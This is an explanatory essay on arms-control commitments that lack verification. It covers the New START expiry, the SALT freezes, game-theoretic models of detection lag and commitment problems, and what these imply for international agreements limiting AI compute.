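# Commitments without verification in arms control and AI compute agreements

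## What it means to commit without verification

On 11 February 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits of New START as long as the United States did the same. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the two countries, had expired six days earlier. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026), had provided for on-site inspections and data exchanges, which Lavrov's promise did not include.

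For decades, rival states have made commitments that neither side can fully check. They freeze a class of weapon during talks, observe limits that neither accepts as final, or postpone a dispute. The United States and China would face the same problem if they wanted to hold back the most dangerous AI development, because they would have few ready tools for checking each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used, though they thought that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for the missing technology.

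### Why rivals want limits, and why a promise is weak

A state can want a limit on its own and a rival's arsenals without trusting the rival. Weapons cost money, and if each side answers the other's purchases, both can end up poorer and no safer. A known ceiling also lets military planners prepare for the force a rival has rather than the largest force it might build. Vladimir Putin gave similar reasons in September 2025, when he first offered to keep to the New START limits after the treaty's end. Gulf News' *Putin says Moscow expects Washington to follow its example* quotes him on avoiding a further arms race and keeping "an acceptable level of predictability and restraint". According to NDTV's *Won't Breach Limits Of Expired Nuclear Treaty If US Does Same*, some analysts thought his motive was the strain that the war in Ukraine was putting on the Russian budget.

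Each side may do better by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it than if both keep it. A government therefore has a reason to cheat if it expects its rival to notice a breach late or never. Even a government that means to keep its word has reason to fear that its rival will cheat, and that fear alone may lead it to start building.

Even a promise written into a treaty is hard to enforce. Kartchner and Pitman (2002), in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, point out that international law has few provisions for enforcing agreements and that very few treaties specify remedies for violations. The injured state can withdraw, impose sanctions, rebuild the forces it gave up or, at the extreme, go to war. An agreement between rivals therefore has to be largely self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it benefits more from keeping it than from breaking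 it.

All of those responses depend on discovering the breach in time. The detection lag is the time between a breach and the point when the other side knows about it and can respond. Breakout is a fast move from compliance to a prohibited capability, and a state that can break out before its rival notices has the least to fear from any response.

In 1946, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about whether a ban on atomic weapons should come before a system for checking it. On 14 June the US representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority over atomic energy. The United States would hand control to it in stages as its system of checks came into operation. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed, for the Soviet Union, that states first ban the weapons and then work out how to check the ban. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1980s chapter from the Stockholm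 peace research institute SIPRI, Americans regarded promises to disarm without adequate control as "empty gestures", while the Soviet side regarded checking without disarmament as tantamount to espionage.

The Soviet suspicion had some basis, because the photographs that prove compliance also reveal targets. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other's aircraft survey its whole territory. The flights would have eased a real American fear of surprise attack, but SIPRI notes that they would also have given the US Strategic Air Command the target data it lacked for an attack of its own. The Soviet Union refused. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar problem with AI. One way to check a data centre's declared work is to rerun part of it, but whoever does so may learn secrets, so the check needs a facility that both sides trust not to leak them.

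Demands for inspection are not always sincere, and a government that says a limit can't be verified may not want the limit. SIPRI cites a count of 22 American proposals on verification, 20 of them with some intrusive element, against 9 Soviet ones, of which 6 were intrusive. Yet during the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), President Nixon told his negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that Nixon must have known the condition had little or no chance of acceptance.

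### From no checking to inspection

Parties to an agreement can check each other's compliance to varying degrees. At the low end, they agree on no procedure for checking and can observe little on their own. The American and Russian pledges of 1991 and 1992 to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons were close to this, since a warhead in a storage bunker isn't visible from above.

One step up, each state monitors the other with its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes how negotiators looked for ways to check compliance without entering the other side's territory. The two agreements that came out of SALT I in 1972 relied on national technical means, and both governments promised not to interfere with them. That promise matters because a state can count missile silos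 by satellite only if they are left uncovered.

Data exchange goes further. Each side declares how many weapons it has and where they are, and the other compares the declaration with what its satellites show. On-site inspection adds inspectors who count the weapons in person. The strongest arrangements combine all these methods and can cover large numbers of weapons. According to *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025), the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe led to the verified elimination of over 50,000 pieces of heavy military equipment.

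"Verification" here means agreed procedures such as data exchange and inspection, and a commitment "without verification" lacks them. (Diplomats have often used the word more widely, and the 1972 agreements use the phrase "national technical means of verification".) States can still monitor each other without these procedures. According to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, Lavrov said that Russia would "closely monitor" what the United States did. Höller (2026) observes in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* that both countries now have to judge compliance from intelligence assessments, and calls that a fragile foundation. How fragile it is depends a good deal on what is being limited, since a bomber base is much harder to hide than a computer file.

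### Three devices for agreeing now and settling later

An *interim arrangement* is a limit that parties accept for a stated or open-ended period while they seek a fuller agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their strategic missile launchers for five years at the number already deployed or under construction, while they continued talks on a lasting limit.

A *provisional boundary* is a line or numerical limit that both sides respect for now without accepting it as final. The armistice line that has divided Korea since 1953 is an example.

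A *deferred settlement* is a promise to decide the main dispute later, in return for restraint now. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization made one in 1993, when they left Jerusalem, refugees and borders to later talks.

One agreement can combine all of these devices. The 1972 freeze was temporary, set a numerical boundary that neither side meant to keep permanently, and put off the harder question of what permanent balance would be fair. Such devices make it easier to agree because neither side gives up its final claim, but they leave open what happens if the later agreement never comes.

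### Treaties, political agreements and one-sided promises

Promises differ in legal force as well as in how far anyone can check them. An agreement is binding under international law if the parties meant it to be, whatever its title. The 1972 freeze was binding in this sense, although under American law it was an executive agreement approved by both houses of Congress rather than a treaty, which would have needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

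A politically binding agreement sets out what each side will do but creates no legal duty to do it. US regulations (eCFR) give the Helsinki Final Act as an example of a document that has political or moral weight but is not an international agreement in the legal sense. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that works to clarify international law, is still drafting a general definition. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented a provisional text in June 2026. It defines such an agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects, such as when a court uses a non-binding text to interpret a treaty.

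A unilateral promise is a statement by one state alone. It may invite a rival to match it, and then the arrangement is reciprocal unilateral restraint. Under the guiding principles that the International Law Commission (2006) adopted, such a promise can bind the state that makes it. The principles draw on the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, in which the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The state must show in clear and specific terms that it intends to be bound, and the declaration must come from someone with the authority to commit it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority by virtue of their office. If the scope of the declaration is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. The state may not then revoke the promise arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary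 depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The declaration imposes no duty on other states unless they have clearly accepted one.

By these tests, Lavrov held the right office, but it is doubtful that Russia meant to take on a legal duty. The promise also lapses if the United States exceeds the limits, and Russia decides whether that has happened.

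Each form has drawbacks. Unilateral steps are quick and need no negotiation, as Kartchner and Pitman note, but a rival may not match them, and a state that gives something up without negotiating can no longer trade it for a concession. Treaties are slow to negotiate but comparatively hard to leave, which is why Fella and colleagues regard them as the most stable form and want them to remain the main goal. Even so, now that New START has ended, every bilateral treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals has either expired or lost one of its parties.

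Whether a commitment is legally binding is separate from whether anyone checks it. The 1972 freeze was legally binding but had no inspections, whereas the Vienna Document, under which states in Europe and beyond exchange information about their conventional forces, is only politically binding but provides for inspections. Getting a promise soon can also conflict with getting it verified. Kartchner and Pitman use the example of the United States and Russia in 2002. A quick informal cut in warheads would have been risky without verification. But if the two had spent years negotiating verification, economic pressure might have shrunk the Russian arsenal in the meantime, and both would have lost the monitoring data that an agreement could have given them.

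### What an agreement on AI would limit

An agreement has to specify what it covers, and nobody can count "dangerous AI" the way they can count missiles. Much of the research and policy therefore focuses on computing power.

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers until the model's predictions improve. Most of these numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both run on specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once. Data centres house thousands of these chips. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on China wrote for Congress,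 describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model.

*Compute* is the processing that these chips do. One can count it in chips or in single arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. The two counts are related in a simple way:

total operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which an agreement or a law restricts the training of a model or requires its developer to declare it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10^25 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, ten thousand chips reach that threshold in about 29 days, and one thousand reach it in about 290. To tell whether a training run has crossed the threshold, a rival therefore has to know how many chips it used and for how long. A cap on the number of chips is easier to monitor,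 but it limits only how fast a state could cross the threshold.

Compute appeals to the designers of agreements partly because increases in it have been one of the main drivers of AI progress. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, describes exponential growth in compute since 2012. Chips are also physical objects with a narrow supply chain, in which a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that tracking chips from the factory would work better than hunting for secret data centres.

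But governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. Scher and Thiergart say that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may later have to cover inference and training after the main run. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, and gain some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute.

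Training a model may occupy thousands of chips for months, but the resulting weights can be copied like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. A state that steals or buys the file gets the model without the training run, and if a developer publishes the weights, as open-model developers do, nobody can recall the copies. A limit on training therefore does little unless the parties also guard existing models, and Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights from theft among the tasks that have to start early.

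A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the picture does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart think that even measurements of power use would probably not settle the question if a state were determined to hide what it was doing. Satellites cannot see a copy of a model's weights at all.

### The kinds of evidence

No limit on AI compute between rival states has a long record, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Game-theoretic models can show when a promise would benefit both sides, but not whether real governments meet those conditions. The history of arms control covers actual rivals with high stakes, including some that kept to limits even though they could monitor each other only from a distance. However, states tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep, and an undetected breach looks like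 compliance.

Territorial disputes add cases that lasted for decades, long enough to show what happens to a "provisional" line. They resemble AI agreements less closely, because troops who cross a line are usually seen within hours. Statistical studies cover many more agreements than any historian can, but governments choose which agreements to make, so it is hard to separate an agreement's effects from the reasons governments made it. Experiments let researchers control the conditions, but they usually involve small sums of money and players who are not governments.

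Technical studies of chips and model weights bear most directly on what a state could hide and for how long, but they provide no evidence about whether it would want to. Existing AI commitments by governments and companies involve the right subject and actors, but most are too recent for those actors to have faced a strong temptation to break them.

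## What formal models say makes such a promise credible

Most formal work on agreements between rivals starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory model in which two parties do better if both hold back than if both compete, but each does best by competing while the other holds back. If they play only once, both compete. But rival states deal with each other for decades, so a state that cheats now can lose the benefits of cooperation later. A small model shows how large that loss has to be to deter cheating.

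### When keeping a limit pays

Suppose two states agree on a limit, and time runs in equal periods. While both keep to the limit, each receives a payoff of *c* per period. A state that cheats undetected receives *t* per period, and in an open arms race each receives *p*, where *t* > *c* > *p*. Cheating is detected after *L* periods, and both states then race permanently, a punishment that theorists call a grim trigger.

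Governments also value a benefit today more than the same benefit later. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, stands for this: a payoff one period away counts for d times its face value, a payoff two periods away for d², and so on. A state that always complies can therefore expect a total of

c / (1 − d)

A state that starts cheating now gets t for L periods and p ever after, for a total of

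[t(1 − d^L) + p × d^L] / (1 − d)

Compliance pays at least as well as cheating if the first total is no smaller than the second, which reduces to

d^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

The fraction compares what a cheater gains in each period before discovery with how much its payoff falls afterwards. The left side shrinks as the lag before discovery grows, so any agreement of this kind fails if the lag is long enough.

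Take t = 5, c = 3 and p = 1, which makes the fraction 0.5. With d = 0.9, the left side is 0.53 for a lag of six periods and 0.48 for a lag of seven, so restraint survives a lag of up to six. The totals are close. Compliance is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if discovery takes six periods and 30.9 if it takes seven. (Six periods are not six years. A government that discounts by a tenth every month is far less patient than one that does so every year.)

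The relationship may also end for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a new technology that makes the limit irrelevant. If the chance of such an ending is 10% per period, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the states can tolerate a lag of only three periods.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition for continuous time. He also let the terms of the deal vary and found that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. In the example above, suppose one state gets 2.5 per period from the deal and the other gets 3.5. The state getting 2.5 will then comply only if the lag is four periods or less, even though the deal's total value is unchanged.

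All this assumes that discovery returns both states to an even race, but the cheating state's head start may have won it a lasting advantage. Suppose it receives *w* per period after discovery instead of *p*. If *w* = 2, the longest tolerable lag falls from six periods to three. If *w* = 3, the same as it would get from restraint, even a one-period lag is too long, however patient the state is. An uncertain advantage has the same effect on a government that goes by averages. For example, a one-in-four chance of 9 per period, with 1 otherwise, also averages 3.

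If the prize takes time to win, the detection lag should be compared with that time. For example, if the secret work takes four periods and a rival that discovers it sooner can still catch up, a lag of three periods is tolerable but a lag of four is not.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the extreme case. Two gunslingers would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot protect the peace, however long they expect to live as neighbours, because the victim would not be alive to retaliate.

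### Settling later when power is shifting

A promise to settle later can also create a *commitment problem*, even if everyone can see everything. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen with deferred settlements because one side may be much stronger by the time the talks resume.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a rising party can credibly promise its rival at most everything they are dividing, minus what the rising party could later secure by fighting. To keep a larger promise, it would have to accept less than it could get by fighting.

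Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and a contest over it lowers each state's payoff by 0.05. The odds are even today, but one state is rising and would win a later contest with probability 0.9. It could then secure 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 through a contest, so the most it can credibly promise its rival is 0.15. The rival can expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from a contest today, so it has reason to fight now, although both states would do better with an enforceable peaceful division.

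The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Fighting destroys 0.10 in all, so avoiding it leaves the two states that much more to divide. If the rising state's chance of winning grows by no more than 0.10 per period, they can revise the division each period and, leaving discounting aside, the rival never gains by fighting. The same move from 0.5 to 0.9 is too large if it happens in one period, because it is four times that limit. Powell shows that comparing the shift per period with the surplus from avoiding a fight also explains breakdowns in several other settings, including civil wars and coups.

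This argument doesn't require either state to be aggressive or misinformed. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and Fearon stresses that it need not fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone. But a stronger Russia would have had reason to press harder there, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

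*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the theory to artificial superintelligence and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The same logic applies if such a system would shift power greatly and quickly, but the theory can't be used to judge whether it would.

### Remedies, and where they fail

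Rivals can start with low stakes and raise them over time. Watson (2002), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, modelled this with two partners who each suspect that the other may be the kind that betrays. A treacherous partner tends to reveal itself while little is at risk. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied partners who take turns paying into a project that yields nothing until it is complete. Neither can recover what it has paid, so they pay in instalments, and some worthwhile projects are never finished.

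Starting small has limits. Cutting a deal to a tenth of its size cuts both the gain from cheating and the punishment to a tenth, so the fraction in the compliance condition stays the same. If the full agreement would fail because the lag is too long, the partners know that the small one won't lead to it. Small steps help when each side doubts the other's motives, or when they can split a large shift in power into smaller ones. In unfinished work mentioned in a note, Fearon found that a dispute over strategic territory leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the military odds. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

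A rising state can also give up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, leaving them less reason to attack. This can work only if the strength is transferable and the state that gave it up can't quietly rebuild it.

Another approach is to hand over something valuable that the giver loses if it cheats. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), discussed the old exchange of hostages as a way for rivals to make promises when no court could enforce them. A bond works the same way with money. If a state forfeits a bond worth *H* when its rival discovers a breach, the compliance condition becomes

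d^L ≥ (t − c) / [t − p + (1 − d)H]

With the earlier numbers, a bond of 10, a third of the whole agreement's value, raises the tolerable lag from six periods to eight. The increase is small for such a large bond because the state forfeits the bond only after discovery and so discounts the loss.

If a rival holds the bond and would profit from keeping it, the rival has reason to invent a breach. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, therefore advised choosing a bond, or "hostage", that the giver values highly and the holder has little use for. Even then, a state that expects to become dominant by breaking the agreement may also expect to get the hostage back.

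*Costly signals* address doubt about intentions. Words alone do little to persuade a rival, because a state that plans to cheat can say the same things as one that doesn't. In July 1914, as Fearon recounts, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" before the Russian warnings arrived, and the warnings changed little. An action persuades if a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating it, such as closing a factory it would need to cheat. But costly signals don't solve the problem of shifting power. In Fearon's model, the deal fails even though the states understand each other's motives perfectly, because the rising state's incentives will change regardless of what it sincerely intends today.

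### Agreeing on the first line

Two states must agree on a limit before they can keep it, and usually several limits would be acceptable to both. Fearon (1998) modelled this choice as a war of attrition in which both states prefer either of two deals to no deal but disagree about which is better. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in.

When states care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to negotiate, because they gain more from holding out for better terms and lose less from delay. An extra 1 per period for ever, for example, is worth 10 today at d = 0.9 but only about 5.3 at d = 0.81. In one of Fearon's examples, leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the model's slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, and the average delay is one year. If they discounted by only 2%, his formula would give an average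 delay of five years.

The same reasoning favours interim arrangements. Fearon finds that states settle sooner if the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time, because they then lose less by accepting a worse deal. This suggests that calling a limit provisional should speed up agreement, but only if the parties believe it. If they expect the limit to last, they have reason to bargain as hard as they would over a permanent one.

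The result depends on negotiators having only two possible deals to choose from. When they can offer any compromise in between, they settle at once in some models, but in others they still hold out to show how little they need a deal.

Fearon thinks holding out for better terms explains much of the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. This suggests that Washington's objections about verification were not the main obstacle. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) sees a similar reluctance today. Leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow are not alarmed enough by the consequences of having no agreement, and each worries that looking eager will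 lead rivals to demand political concessions in return for arms control.

A *focal point* can shorten the argument. Schelling used the term for a solution that people settle on because it stands out, even if they cannot talk to each other. A river or a round number can therefore serve as a provisional line. Such a line is also easier to hold than one a little further on, because a state that lets its rival cross the first line has no other obvious place to resist.

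A conspicuous line can still be unacceptable to one side. If it is far from an even split, the disadvantaged state has more reason to cheat. There may also be two conspicuous lines, each favouring a different side. For example, the current position and equal numbers are both natural places to stop an arms race, and a state that is ahead will usually prefer the current position.

### When inspection is itself a threat

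Inspectors can make the compliance condition easier to meet by shortening the lag. If the lag is zero, d^L equals 1 and the condition always holds. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states so seldom use inspections this way.

In their basic model one state may arm and its rival may watch it. A deal without inspections, which they call closed, is possible if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

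Here *k* is the cost of trying to arm for one period, *λ* is the chance the attempt succeeds in that period, and *τ* is the chance the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is how much better off the state would be newly armed than caught and punished. *S* is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming or conflict. The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. The faster the state can arm, and the more the new weapons would change, the better the rival's own intelligence has to be for the promise to be credible.

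If that intelligence isn't good enough, the state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Even a rival that responds slowly would be no worse off than without a deal, because it would learn of the arming at once and could still respond the same way.

But inspection can also expose targets and weaknesses, as the Soviet Union feared in 1955, and the rival may then do better by attacking or outbuilding the inspected state than by keeping the bargain. So a deal needs enough openness to expose cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If exposing cheating takes more openness than that, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

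Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on three arms rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In one of them, Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the sites Iraq obstructed were mostly those that bore on his safety. They conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting Saddam. That is harder to establish, because the United States wanted him gone and might not have been satisfied even by fully open inspections.

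Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspection, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies and newspapers. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, where factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use. Checking limits on these would have required inspectors, and in 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover stocks that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

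The Cold War case comes closest to a controlled test. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, negotiators settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. By then, Moscow had also concluded that inspection would embarrass its military more than weaken it. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

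The cases support the view that fear of exposure is real and that clever inspection methods can reduce it. They are weaker evidence that this fear is the main reason arms control is rare. The paper selects its own cases and judges the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said, and officials who dislike an agreement have good reason to cite spying. Fearon weighs the evidence from the 1950s differently and considers hard bargaining the main reason.

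Coe and Vaynman name several things that could ease the problem. One is a third party that checks compliance and reports nothing else, though both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and keep spies out. Better sensors would also help by making inspectors unnecessary, as would open societies, which are easier to watch from outside.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how the trade-off depends on two features of a technology: how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. A rival needs closer inspection when the uses look alike, and inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. The study covers 24 weapons technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed over time.

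| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Cases | Examples | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Limits with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Often narrow bans, some with intrusive inspection |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Limits watched from a distance or with restricted inspection |
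| Hard to tell apart | Widely | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites | Almost nothing |

The authors call the last group a "dead zone". The only agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Space technology entered the zone during the 1970s, as spacecraft became able to dock with satellites and therefore to repair or sabotage them. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose sensitive information. Poor relations between the two governments during part of that time could also explain the failure, although the 1978–79 talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

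Even within this small literature, explanations differ for why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 while the talks that led to the 1972 limits succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered independently that military missiles moved into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and a state that lets a rival read that code may reveal the workings of many of its other systems. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, and accept that a rival could then respond only after a violation had caused harm.

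Their forecast concerns AI systems, but a limit on compute would apply to chips and data centres. Their data offer little guidance on these because they exclude components such as microprocessors and the means of production. A cap on all large training runs would also avoid the need to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman consider a comparable idea in a note on the interwar years, when the powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Cheating would have been easier to spot, but the economy would have lost its cars and lorries. A compute cap would similarly sacrifice whatever useful civilian work fell above the limit.

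### What the models assume and cannot show

Meeting the compliance condition makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race, racing is its best reply, even with a lag of zero. The tolerable lag is also sensitive to the payoffs. It drops from six periods to three if undetected cheating yields 7 instead of 5, and no government knows these payoffs for itself, let alone for its rival.

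Punishment is simpler in the models than in practice. After a breach, both states would gain from a new agreement, so the threat never to make one is less credible. Under a grim trigger, one false alarm also ends the agreement for good. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring may miss a breach but never produces false alarms, and they acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain.

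Most of these models include only two states and treat each as a single decision-maker, so they leave out companies that want to keep selling and third countries that never signed. Their predictions also fail in some important cases. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in the standard models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state should keep the peace while its power grows, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

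Fearon (1998) also gives a reason states tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep: they bargain seriously only where they think they can enforce the result. Otherwise, they may discuss how monitoring could work, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all.

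## Interim arms limits watched from a distance

From 1972 to 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles without inspections, and for the last nine of those years no agreement on these missiles was in force. When New START expired in February 2026, Russia proposed to keep limits in place in much the same way. These are the closest precedents for a numerical limit that two rivals call temporary and can monitor only from a distance.

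### The freeze of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July, and it capped the number of missile submarines and their launch tubes.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
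| Launch tubes on submarines | up to 710 | up to 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | up to 44 | up to 62 |

To reach the full number of submarine tubes, a country had to retire an older launcher for each tube it added. The text gave no figure for land-based launchers. The Soviet total was an American intelligence estimate, and Soviet negotiators did not supply their own figure.

The five-year agreement required the two governments to keep negotiating a fuller one. Either could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk.

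Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide launchers from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. When the US Air Force put large shelters over missile silos during modernisation work, the Soviet side objected, and in 1977 the Americans cut the shelters to about half their size. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted that it had not finished dismantling 41 old launchers on time, which the Americans already knew. It agreed to keep its next missile submarines from starting sea trials until the work was done.

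The freeze covered launchers but not warheads, and both countries were learning to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. By 1978 the United States had put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles. Those 1,046 missiles could strike about 6,600 separate targets, although the number of launchers hadn't changed. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s. It had 308 silos for its largest missile, the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads.

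The freeze let both sides shift money from silos to warheads, but it did not cause the growth in warheads, since the United States had tested multiple-warhead missiles before the talks began. This growth was arguably more dangerous than extra launchers would have been, because a missile with ten warheads can threaten several enemy silos and is itself a tempting target.

Vague wording allowed more growth. The agreement banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed how big a heavy missile was. The United States announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. Soviet forces then replaced many of their light missiles with the much larger SS-19, which counted as heavy under the American definition but broke no agreed rule.

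### Keeping limits that were not in force

The five-year interim agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before the fuller agreement was ready. In late September, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had announced that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with the interim agreement if the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet government issued a nearly identical statement.

Separate statements also avoided a problem in American law. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) describes a 1961 act that forbids the president to bind the country to militarily significant arms limits without a treaty or legislation. A statement of intention creates no such obligation. But without an obligation, either side can change its mind more easily, a drawback Bunn and Rhinelander also see in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, the matched withdrawals of short-range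 weapons in 1991.

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. Congress had asked for equal limits after the unequal ones of 1972, and SALT II allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. At most 1,320 of these could be multi-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and at most 1,200 could be multi-warhead missiles. SALT II also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry, which the 1972 freeze had not done.

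A satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The SALT II negotiators therefore agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Each side could apply this rule by watching the other's flight tests, whereas counting the actual warheads would have required inspectors. The two governments also exchanged figures on their forces, so SALT II had a small element of verification, but it had no inspectors.

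Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never held one. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed during his campaign, but in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The Soviet Union never reduced its launchers and bombers to the treaty's limit of 2,250. Its total stayed close to the about 2,500 it had at signing.

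The arrangement held partly because each government expected to lose from an open race. American supporters of the limits argued that the Soviet Union, with its large missiles and active production lines, could add warheads faster than the United States could. Keeping the limits also required little sacrifice for some years, but in June 1985 Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle a Poseidon submarine because a new Trident submarine would otherwise have taken the country over the limit of 1,200. The Soviet navy was cutting the missile sections out of its own older submarines as new ones entered service. These dismantlings are the best evidence that the limits had any effect, although some of the submarines were close to retirement anyway.

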